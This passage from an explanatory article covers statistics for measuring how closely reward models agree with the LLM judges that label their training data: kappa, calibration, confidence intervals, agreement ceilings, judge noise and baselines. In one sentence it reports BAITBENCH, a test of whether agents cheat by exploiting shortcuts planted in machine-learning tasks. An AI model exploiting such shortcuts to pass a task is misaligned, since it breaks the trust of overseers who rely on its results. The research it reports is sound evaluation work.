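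A narrower test changes only the wording of the test responses, which Razin and colleagues did by paraphrasing or translating them. Reward models with the usual scalar output did better than "implicit" ones, which compute their score from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of the response. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better, so one kind of test can't replace the other.

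### AgentRM

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter reward model that is a useful case of transfer across agent tasks. In three training environments, an agent explores a tree of possible actions, and each state in the tree gets a value based on the final rewards of the attempts that pass through it. The reward model learns to predict these values by minimizing squared error, rather than learning from a judge's comparisons.

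Xia and colleagues call the three training environments held-in and six others held-out. They test best-of-5 against a single attempt by the same Llama 3 8B agent, and the table shows the percentage of tasks or goals completed.

| Environment | In training? | Single attempt | Best-of-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop (online shopping) | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 | +4.6 |
| Alfworld (household tasks) | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 | +16.6 |
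| Sciworld (science experiments) | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 | +1.6 |
| Babyai (moving around rooms) | No | 52.1 | 70.6 | +18.5 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | No | 22.5 | 30.0 | +7.5 |
| Pddl (planning puzzles) | No | 37.7 | 33.3 | −4.4 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 80.0 | +28.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up data) | No | 76.1 | 82.1 | +6.0 |
| ToolOperation (editing data) | No | 41.6 | 43.9 | +2.3 |

The overall score, weighted by the number of test tasks, rose from 52.7 to 61.5. An untrained Llama 3 8B judge choosing among five attempts reached 52.1. The reward model helped in five of the six held-out environments, including Maze, which had the largest gain of any environment. That gain may be based on few tasks, since every Maze score is a multiple of 4, as it would be with 25 mazes.

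The agent in the table had no special training. Xia and colleagues also tested the agent whose attempts had supplied the reward model's training data, and which had itself been trained on expert examples. Its gains in the three held-in environments were larger, at 9.6, 23.2 and 9.5 points, although this test used different versions of two of the environments. The same reward model raised the overall score of a Llama 3 agent with 70 billion parameters by 12.6 points, and that of a weaker agent called AgentGen by 5.9. The reward model therefore transferred to new agents as well as new tasks, although it lowered AgentGen's score on Sciworld by 3.3 points.

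Transfer also depended on the training environment. A reward model trained only on Webshop improved results on Sciworld by 16.3 points, more than the 14.4-point gain from one trained on Sciworld itself. One trained only on Alfworld slightly worsened results on Webshop. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because Alfworld's final reward records only success or failure, while the other two give partial credit.

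These are good results for transfer, but they can't be converted into pairwise agreement. A best-of-5 result depends on how much the five attempts differ, and ranking the four unchosen attempts correctly doesn't improve it. The results were also measured against the environment's own reward, so a reward model trained on a judge's preferences might transfer better or worse.

### Kappa, alpha and rank correlation

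Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected from two labellers who choose independently, each with its own usual frequencies, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With two equally common labels, chance agreement c is 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. When the developer randomises the order of each pair, "first" and "second" are about equally common. Kappa is then twice the agreement minus one, so it adds no information.

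Cohen's kappa is more useful when the labels have a meaning. Suppose each pair compares a newer agent with an older one, and the judge and the reward model each prefer the newer agent in 80% of pairs. Independent choices would match 68% of the time, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.375.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, and two judges labelled each run as cheating or not. They agreed on 93.6% of all runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On one family of tasks they agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was 0.52. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 50% overall and 72% on that family, where one label was much more common. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), two judges checked 2,000 trajectories of caregiver agents for safety and disagreed on 47. Their kappa was 0.87,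 about the same as the overall figure in *BAITBENCH*, although their raw agreement was four points higher.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it can take the size of a disagreement into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For graded labels, disagreement is often the squared difference. On a scale from −2 ("second much better") to 2 ("first much better"), the disagreement between 1 and 2 is 1, and between −2 and 2 it is 16. If the average disagreement is 0.6 on the real pairs and 3.0 when the labels are shuffled, alpha is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The developer first has to convert score gaps into the judge's five grades, because the reward model's zero point and scale are arbitrary and comparing its raw scores with the grades would be meaningless.

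Rank correlation compares two orderings of the attempts at one task. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties it equals twice the agreement rate, minus one. Averaging tau over tasks gives every task equal weight, whereas pooling all pairs gives a task with ten attempts 45 times the weight of a task with two. Computing one correlation across all tasks would be a mistake, because each task's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant.

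*Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model for videos of robots and reports Kendall's tau on data unlike its training data. Training with a Bradley–Terry loss gave a tau of 0.325, and training a separate output on both videos together gave 0.655. If there are no ties, these values correspond to ordering 66% and 83% of pairs correctly.

If the reward model will be used to choose the best attempt, the developer can directly measure how well it chooses. *SWE-RM* (2025) does this for coding agents, with 32 runs on each of 500 tasks. It compares how often the selected run solves the task with how often at least one of the available runs does.

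### Log loss and calibration

Unlike all of these measures, log loss, the training loss computed on test pairs, depends on how confident the reward model is. A reward model that is right on 80% of pairs and always predicts 80% for its preferred trajectory has a log loss of 0.50. If it always predicts 99% instead, agreement is still 80%, but log loss rises to 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair.

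A calibration curve shows where the probabilities go wrong. The developer places the higher-scored trajectory first in every pair, groups the pairs by predicted probability, and finds how often the judge agrees in each group. In this invented example, the reward model becomes too confident as the gap grows:

| Average prediction | Judge agrees | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 300 |
| 75% | 69% | 400 |
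| 95% | 83% | 300 |

Averaging the differences, weighted by the number of pairs, gives a calibration error of 6.3 points. This average can be low even if the reward model is overconfident on coding tasks and underconfident on web searches, because opposite errors can cancel out. A reward model that predicts 50% for every pair can be perfectly calibrated but useless, so calibration can supplement agreement but not replace it.

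### How precise the figure is

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an agreement rate p on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% agreement on 200 pairs, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 86%.

Pairs from one task are rarely independent. The reward model may misunderstand the task and get all of its pairs wrong, and pairs can share a trajectory. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With m pairs per task, the standard error grows by a factor of

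√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 200 pairs include 5 from each of 40 tasks, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is √2.2, or 1.48, which raises the standard error from 2.8 to 4.2 points. The interval then runs from about 72% to 88%, as wide as it would be with 91 independent pairs.

Adding pairs from the same tasks reduces the standard error very little. Judging all 45 pairs among each task's ten attempts would give 1,800 pairs, nine times as many, but at the same ρ the standard error would fall only to about 3.6 points. Judging one pair from each of 200 tasks would give a standard error of 2.8 points. A developer with a fixed budget for test labels should therefore spend it on pairs from more tasks.

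The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found a correlation of 0.48 between the results of repeated attempts at the same task, though it did not measure agreement with a judge. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed the correction from real data. It tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. The correction can also change conclusions, as Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* when examining nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The test was too small to resolve four of the gaps reliably, and grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

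A developer can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole tasks, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. *ClawsBench* uses it for success rates, and it works the same way for agreement:

1. Compute the agreement rate for each test task.
2. Draw as many tasks as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the agreement rates of the drawn tasks.
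4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

This gives each task equal weight. To give each pair equal weight, the developer pools the pairs of the drawn tasks in step 3. With only five or six tasks, the interval can't be trusted. If several tasks come from one repository, drawing repositories instead of tasks is safer. Grouping doesn't always matter, though. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt changes affect judges, recomputed its intervals with the data grouped by source document, and all of its conclusions held.

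To compare two reward models, the developer should score the same test pairs with both, then resample the pairs and recalculate the difference in agreement each time. Suppose one model agrees with the judge on 80% of 200 independent pairs and the other on 76%. If the two results are treated as independent, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 4.1 points. But if the models differ on only 20 pairs, with the first agreeing with the judge on 14 and the second on the other 6, the standard error is 2.2 points. Neither calculation includes the variation from retraining with a different random seed, so Le and colleagues average over three runs.

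### Breaking the figure down

Overall agreement depends on the mix of test pairs. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a model that judges whether a coding agent succeeded, correctly classified 85% of successful trajectories but only 64% of failed ones. The same model would be about 83% accurate on a test set with 90% successes and about 75% accurate on one with equal numbers of successes and failures. Four breakdowns are particularly useful for a reward model trained on a judge's preferences.

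The first is task type. In Plan-RewardBench, scalar reward models did well on error recovery but little better than guessing on refusals. A developer who plans to use the reward model for one kind of task needs the agreement rate on that kind.

Agreement may fall as both trajectories get longer, and it may also depend on which one is longer. If the reward model agrees with the judge on 90% of pairs where the judge preferred the longer trajectory and on 60% of the others, it probably overrates length.

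Breaking agreement down by score gap shows how much of the result comes from easy pairs. If agreement is 95% on pairs with a gap above 2 and 60% on pairs with a gap below 0.5, a test set with 70% wide gaps and 30% narrow ones would give 84.5% overall, and the reverse mixture would give 70.5%. Late in training, when most of an agent's attempts are about equally good, agreement on narrow-gap pairs is the relevant figure.

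For agent models, the developer should report agreement separately for pairs by the same agent and pairs by different agents. A reward model can do well on pairs by different agents by recognising the stronger agent's style, but best-of-n usually compares attempts by a single agent. Each row of the breakdown should also include the number of tasks and a confidence interval. Even 80% agreement on 25 independent pairs has a standard error of 8 points, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 70%.

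## How high agreement can go, and what to compare it with

A reward model can't match every verdict of a judge that sometimes changes its answer. The agreement ceiling is the highest expected held-out agreement any predictor could reach, given the judge's randomness. Developers can estimate it from self-agreement, how often the judge gives the same verdict when asked about the same pair again.

### From self-agreement to the ceiling

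Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability p each time it sees the pair, and never answers "tie". Two separate verdicts match if both favour A or both favour B, so

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best any predictor can do is to name the likelier verdict every time, which is right with probability

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

If the judge prefers one response with probability p = 0.9, its self-agreement is 82% and the ceiling is 90%. The ceiling is higher because the best predictor always picks the response the judge usually prefers, while the judge's second verdict is as random as its first. A reward model can therefore agree with the judge more often than the judge agrees with itself.

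*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of tweets in 13 languages, proposes that the agreement between human annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a counterexample in which models scored 67% and people scored 57% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

In practice, p differs from pair to pair, and the developer knows only the average self-agreement, s. This narrows the ceiling to a range. If m is the larger of p and 1 − p for one pair, solving the first formula for m gives

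m = (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) / 2

This curve starts at 50% when self-agreement is 50% and ends at 100% when it is 100%. In between it bulges above the straight line m = self-agreement, so the average of m is at least s. Because the curve flattens as it rises, pairs with unequal self-agreement also have a lower average m than pairs that all have self-agreement s. Together these give

s ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

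| Average self-agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% |

If the judge repeats its own verdict 75% of the time, the ceiling on a predictor's agreement with it is between 75% and 85%. The ceiling is 75% if the judge is certain about half of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, because the best predictor then matches it on all of the certain pairs and half of the others. The ceiling is 85% if the judge gives its likelier verdict 85% of the time on every pair. Allowing ties as a third verdict leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper one to 86%.

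Two verdicts per pair are enough to estimate s, but not to tell these cases apart. Asking three times and averaging the share of verdicts on the majority side overstates the ceiling, because at least two of the three verdicts always agree, and even coin flips would average 75%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a related bias in ceilings calculated from a few human labels per text. A developer can avoid overstating the ceiling by using the majority of ten verdicts to predict an eleventh, though this slightly understates it.

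Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI judges about each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times, in random display order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against its majority, so the ceiling on agreement is about 86%. The ceiling is about 97% for 14 of the pairs, where only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, and about 76% for the other 15, where 23.6% did. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so a more ordinary test set would probably have a higher ceiling.

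Randomness in the judge also lowers the scores of reward models that are well below the ceiling. If the judge's more likely verdict has probability 0.9 on every pair, and the reward model picks that verdict on 90% of pairs, measured agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Testing against majority votes would bring the figure closer to 90%, but each vote requires several verdicts per pair. In Yagubyan's data, it took 3 verdicts per pair to reproduce the 50-verdict majority 90% of the time and 11 to reproduce it 95% of the time. The less stable pairs needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%.

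The ceiling is an expected value, so a reward model's measured agreement can exceed it by chance on a small test set. With a ceiling of 60% and 100 test pairs, 67% wouldn't be surprising.

### Noise that a temperature of zero hides

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so a judge that leans 51% towards A answers A every time, as does one that leans 99%. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. By the formula, a 70% repeat rate puts the ceiling on agreement between 70% and 82%, while the same judge at temperature zero appears to have almost no noise.

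Even at temperature zero, some randomness remains. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. This puts the ceiling on a reward model's agreement with that judge between 95.1% and 97.5%. Across the four judges, the rate of differing verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences on servers that process many requests together, but did not test this.

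Although Claude Haiku 4.5 looks almost perfectly reliable by this measure, its flip rate on MT-Bench was 12.3% in tests by Norman and colleagues. A reward model isn't given the display order, so if the order is random, it can match the judge on only half of the pairs that flip, on average. The ceiling on agreement is therefore 1 − f/2, where f is the share of verdicts that depend on the order. For Haiku 4.5, that is about 94%.

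Changing the temperature has little effect on this problem. Feng and colleagues tested two Qwen3 judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. For the smaller judge, their measure of instability within a pair stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 on easy pairs and at about 0.38 on hard ones.

Rewording the prompt reveals more noise. Yagubyan rewrote the judging prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of these may have been close pairs whose majority would have changed even if the same prompt had been run again, and 20 cases are too few for a precise rate.

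Prompt wording affects the ceiling differently from display order. If every label comes from the same prompt, the effects of its wording are consistent, and a reward model could in principle learn them. But that part of the agreement is of little use to a developer who wants the model to learn the rubric rather than accidents of phrasing. For a more realistic self-agreement figure, the developer can ask the judge again with the order swapped and the prompt reworded. This won't reveal a bias that persists through both changes, such as a preference for long reports, but such a bias doesn't lower the ceiling, because the reward model can learn it.

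### What filtering does to the figure

Suppose the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders on 82% of the test pairs, and the reward model matches 85% of those verdicts. On the other 18%, a verdict from one random order is a coin flip, so the model matches half. Overall agreement is

0.82 × 85% + 0.18 × 50% = 78.7%

A developer who drops the inconsistent pairs will report 85% agreement for the same reward model, but the ceiling also rises, from 91% to 100%. With or without those pairs, the model's agreement is 70% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

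Filtered agreement measures how well the model learned the judge's stable preferences, while unfiltered agreement measures how well it predicts a single verdict. Both are valid, but comparing a filtered figure with an unfiltered one is misleading, so the developer should report both, along with the share of pairs removed.

Removing ties can have a similar effect. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and human raters preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Only 2% of the pairs were ties, but removing them raised agreement to 99.7%.

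Filtering may also explain the gap between raw agreement and Cohen's kappa that Norman and colleagues report. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding those that people called ties, but its kappa was only 0.51. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The reported kappa seems to include the ties, which would account for much of the difference.

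### Simple rules and other judges as baselines

Guessing gives 50% agreement, but this is rarely a useful baseline, because a simple rule can often predict a judge better than that.

The simplest rule uses only length. The developer checks on the training pairs whether the judge tends to prefer the longer or the shorter trajectory, then applies that preference to the test pairs. If this rule agrees with the judge on 64% of the test pairs, a reward model that agrees on 70% is only six points better. For Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues selected pairs across a range of lengths and levels of tool use to make such shortcuts less effective.

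Another rule is to prefer the attempt that succeeded. Suppose exactly one attempt succeeded in 40% of the pairs, and the judge preferred the successful attempt in 90% of these. With half credit for the remaining pairs, the rule's agreement with the judge is 66%. A reward model that scores about the same may have learned only to detect success. Agreement on pairs where both attempts succeeded or both failed would show whether it learned anything else from the rubric.

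A small prompted judge is a stronger baseline, and a real alternative to training a reward model. *ParaAgent* (2026) compares two judges with human labels on 100 agent trajectories:

| Judge | Quality | Faithfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The smaller judge did about as well on two of the three questions, and the seven-point gap on faithfulness is uncertain because there were only 100 trajectories. The verdicts were on single trajectories, so the smaller judge might do better or worse on pairs.

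The last baseline is the judge's agreement with a second strong judge using the same rubric. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the study of caregiver agents for people with dementia, used Qwen3.5-397B for the training rewards. As a check, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the same 2,000 trajectories, ten from each of 200 scenarios. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.91 for the total reward and 0.85 to 0.91 for its three parts. On five other rubrics, it ranged from 0.78 for how natural the caregiver sounded to 0.88 for progress on the care task.

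If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.91 means that the judges put about 87% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order, and 0.78 means about 79%. Agreement would probably be lower for two attempts at the same scenario, because those attempts are more alike.

The study also examined the 200 trajectories on which the judges differed most. In 42% of them, the caregiver mixed two communication strategies, and the judges disagreed about whether the mixture suited the patient. In another 28%, they disagreed over one or two uses of "dear" or of simplified phrasing, which DeepSeek penalised more often. A more precise rubric could resolve some of these disagreements.

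Two judges can each be fairly consistent and still disagree with each other. Yagubyan's two judges gave the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 pairs (76%), even though 50 verdicts per pair had averaged out most of their randomness. On three of the other seven pairs, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Cross-judge agreement helps a developer interpret the reward model's agreement with the labelling judge. Suppose a second judge agrees with the labelling judge on 80% of the test pairs. A reward model that reaches 84% has probably learned some preferences particular to the labelling judge. If it reaches only 72%, the second judge is a closer substitute for the labelling judge, though it costs more to run.

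### Codifying the Judge

*Codifying the Judge* is one of the few studies to report how well a Bradley–Terry reward model agrees with the judge that labelled its training data. It also tests a cheaper source of labels, a set of 80 short Python programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each program scores a chat answer on one criterion, such as relevance or clarity, using simple features of the text. Another program kept the most accurate ones and combined their votes into a single preference.

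The experiment used two existing datasets of chat answers, Prometheus and JudgeLM, both with preference labels from GPT-4. For each dataset, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B as a reward model twice on 20,000 pairs, once with GPT-4's labels and once with the programs' labels. They then tested the models on other pairs labelled by GPT-4 and on RewardBench, which contains different kinds of prompts and answers.

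| Training pairs | Labels from | Labelling cost | Agreement with GPT-4 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.23% | 52.23% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.20% | 55.83% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.24% | 57.52% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.79% | 61.57% |

The 97.23% is less impressive next to the baselines. The same 3-billion-parameter model, prompted as a judge without any training, agreed with GPT-4 on 94.12% of the Prometheus pairs and 83.68% of the JudgeLM pairs. Eight of the programs, voting together, reached 88.78% on Prometheus. Most of these pairs must be easy, partly because the researchers removed ties and unclear cases.

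Noise in GPT-4's labels doesn't explain the reward model's lower agreement on JudgeLM, 90.24%. A prompted Qwen2.5-14B agreed with GPT-4 on 97.97% of those pairs, and no predictor can be expected to exceed the ceiling set by label noise, so that ceiling must be about 98% or higher. The reward model therefore has a lot of room for improvement, although the larger Qwen judge had the advantage of reading both answers together.

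High agreement with GPT-4 also didn't carry over to other data. The model with 97.23% agreement scored 52.23% on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%. On requests for dangerous information, it preferred the refusal in only 10% of pairs. All 21 prompted judges in the study by Norman and colleagues scored at least 82.9% on RewardBench.

The programs' labels gave better RewardBench results on both datasets, but this is only modest evidence for them. The gains were about four points, from scores not far above guessing, and with Prometheus the programs' labels gave a worse result on the hard chat questions. The stated costs also leave out the 500 GPT-4 labels per dataset that the researchers used to select and combine the programs. Including these at GPT-4's price per label would still leave a large saving, but it would be around 20-fold instead of around 50-fold.

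The reward models trained on the programs' labels agreed with GPT-4 more often than the programs did, by 3.4 points on Prometheus and 1.7 on JudgeLM. Part of this gap arises because the programs' verdicts were random wherever the programs abstained. Training may also have averaged out some of their mistakes. A reward model can therefore agree with a third party more often than its training labels do.

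### Published levels of agreement

Figures for a reward model's agreement with its own labelling judge are hard to find, particularly for agent trajectories. Some studies of agents have no reward model to test. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, a judge compares every pair of attempts at a task, and each attempt's training reward is the sum of its comparison results. Other studies test reward models on agent trajectories, but against labels from a source other than the model's own labelling judge.

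The closest comparison outside chat is *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 312,000 grades from a GPT-o3 judge that rated LinkedIn search results from 0 to 4. *SAGE* used grades instead of Bradley–Terry comparisons because hiding poor results required fixed thresholds. In searches for people, the trained model agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.81, using linear weights that give partial credit for near misses. The trained model cost 92 times less to use than the judge. A smaller model, trained to copy the eight-billion-parameter model, agreed with that model at a kappa of 0.77.

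Human experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83, which the LinkedIn team calls the practical ceiling for any judge. This is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit, for the same reason that self-agreement isn't a strict limit.

| Study | What it compares | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Codifying the Judge* | Reward models and the GPT-4 judge that labelled their data | Chat answers, without ties or unclear pairs | 97.2% and 90.2% |
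| Le and colleagues, *SAGE* | A grading model and the judge it learned from | Search results | Kappa of 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | The best scalar reward model and labels from other judges | Tool-using trajectories, confirmed pairs only | 69.2% |
| Chi and colleagues | A reward model and the votes of users | Websites built by agents | 70.2% |
| Yagubyan | Two prompted judges | Close pairs of chat answers | 76% |

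The difference between 97% and 69% is weak evidence about which reward model is better, because the first model was trained on the same judge's labels and tested on easy pairs, while the second was trained on other data and tested on harder pairs, some with deliberately subtle faults. A developer who measures 85% agreement on agent trajectories can't tell from these studies whether that is high, but could find out by running the baselines on the same test pairs and asking the judge again about a sample of them.

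## Agreement with the judge compared with people, outcomes and the rubric

A reward model can agree with its judge on 90% of unseen pairs and still copy every systematic error the judge makes. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of bug fixes and picks the better fix in 800 of them. In the other 200, it picks the worse fix because that fix has the longer closing message. A reward model trained on this judge's labels for other pairs learns to reward long closing messages. It matches the judge on 900 of the 1,000 pairs, including all 200 mistakes, and disagrees on 100 pairs that the judge got right. It therefore picks the better fix in 700 pairs, 100 fewer than the judge.

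If the judge's 200 mistakes had no pattern, the reward model would have none to learn. It could then pick the better fix in as many as 900 pairs while still agreeing with the judge 90% of the time.

### Random mistakes and shared biases

A reward model learns a shared preference from similar pairs, so the majority of their labels matters more than any single label. If the judge errs at random on 30% of a group of similar pairs, the majority of five labels is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But if the judge prefers the worse trajectory 70% of the time when that trajectory has the longer closing message, the majority of five labels on such pairs is right 16% of the time and the majority of 25 only 2%, so more labels make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

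Adding judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining several judges, models hidden factors, such as verbosity and formality, that influence all of them. Most earlier methods treat the judges' errors as independent or as unstructured noise.

Reward models can favour answers for their style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art reward models favour the writing style of certain families of language models. Many of the answers in public preference datasets come from those families, so other reward models trained on the same data probably share the bias.

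### The RLAIF study

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct comparison of human and AI labels. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF replaces the human labels with a language model's. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, generating helpful dialogue and generating harmless dialogue.

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, as the judge. For each pair of responses, they recorded the judge's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2", swapped the responses, asked again and averaged the results into a soft label. The swap mattered because the judge chose the same position both times in 18% of summary pairs. They then trained two much smaller versions of PaLM 2 as reward models, one on the soft labels and one on human labels. The table shows how often the judge and each reward model matched human preferences.

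| Task | Judge | Reward model, AI labels | Reward model, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

All of these figures measure agreement with people's preferences, and none measures how well the reward model copied PaLM 2. If the figures in the first row came from a single set of pairs, the reward model trained on AI labels could have agreed with its judge on between 52% and 96% of them. The reward models trained on human labels had an advantage because their training and test labels came from the same source.

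The gap in accuracy mostly disappeared when Lee and colleagues trained language models against the reward models. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. When people compared the two directly, they preferred each 50% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the AI-feedback and human-feedback models were preferred to the starting model 63% and 64% of the time. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model.

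In another experiment on summaries, the more accurate reward model led to the worse final model. Lee and colleagues made one set of labels with a basic prompt to pick the better summary, and another with a detailed prompt that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage and required reasoning first.

| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labels match people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model matches people | 77.9% | 74.2% |
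| People prefer the final model's summaries | 41% | 59% |

The better final model had the more accurate labels but the less accurate reward model. Correcting for length narrows the last row to 45% and 55% without changing the order. Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from this single comparison, and they don't establish a cause, though overoptimisation is one possibility. Still, accuracy against people's preferences, a more relevant standard than the judge's, didn't identify the better reward model here, despite a gap of nearly four points.

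The study also contains signs of both kinds of error. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, the labels matched people's preferences on 62.7% of summary pairs, but a reward model trained on those labels matched them on 66.4%. This was despite the labels being tested on easier pairs, only those on which people were confident. Training presumably averaged out some of the judge's random mistakes.

Averaging over several lines of reasoning didn't improve the large judge's agreement with people. Agreement was 78.0% with its single most likely line of reasoning, and between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature, with the average of 16 randomly sampled ones. Using 16 samples instead of 4 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, which suggests that the samples shared most of the remaining mistakes.

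### Judges and people on agent work

Judges have improved a great deal since PaLM 2, but they still often disagree with the people an agent works for. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and questions, received a complete data analysis report from each of two unnamed agents and chose one. Three judges then compared 500 of these pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users on 66.2% of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2%.

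Each pair received only one vote, so it isn't clear how often a second user would have agreed with the first. But random disagreement between users can't explain why the judges leaned in a different direction from people:

| Report with | Users chose it | Judges chose it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
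| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

A reward model trained on these judges' verdicts would probably give more credit than users do for tool calls and files, and less for figures. Learning to do this would increase its agreement with the judges.

The users' choices are also an imperfect standard. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The individual judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, and the users chose it in 40.5%. In one pair, the user chose a survival analysis with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other report, which two of them praised for not treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. The judges decided which report was more correct, so these results don't prove that the users were wrong. But a user who wants a quick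 answer may well miss a statistical error, and a developer may not want a reward model to learn the resulting preference.

Because of these disagreements, the judges also ranked the 12 language models behind the agents differently from the users, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of the difference is noise, since each model appears only about 83 times in the 500 pairs.

Judges differ from programmers in similar ways. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested 13 judges and reward models on code completions, edits and chat answers. For each setting, the table gives the best automated result, excluding verdicts that changed with display order, and how often the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original user.

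| Setting | Best judge | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Code completions | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Code edits | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat about code | 67.4% | 70.0% |

The annotators saw only 30 pairs per setting, so their figures have standard errors of 7 to 9 points, and their lead on chat could easily be due to chance. The figure for edits is low partly because of the task, since people also often disagreed with the user there. The two reward models in the study did worse than guessing on edits, at 45.8% and 47.0%.

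To find out what the judges valued, the study had a language model mark which response in each pair did better on each of a list of criteria. It then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. Each regression is a linear Bradley–Terry model with named features, so the developers' weights can be compared directly with each judge's. The weights differed significantly on eight criteria. In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanations and too little to details specific to the user's problem. In completions and edits, they undervalued code that makes its meaning explicit.

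The question put to the judge affects agreement at least as much as the choice of judge. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) asked a judge to label the purpose of each action by a coding agent, and people gave the same label 92.7% to 99.0% of the time on one benchmark. The human audit of Plan-RewardBench found that people can also be consistent when they have explicit criteria. But explicit criteria don't guarantee an accurate judge. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests phone agents, the main judge passed 79 criteria that people had failed, and an alternative judge passed 188. The alternative judge gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

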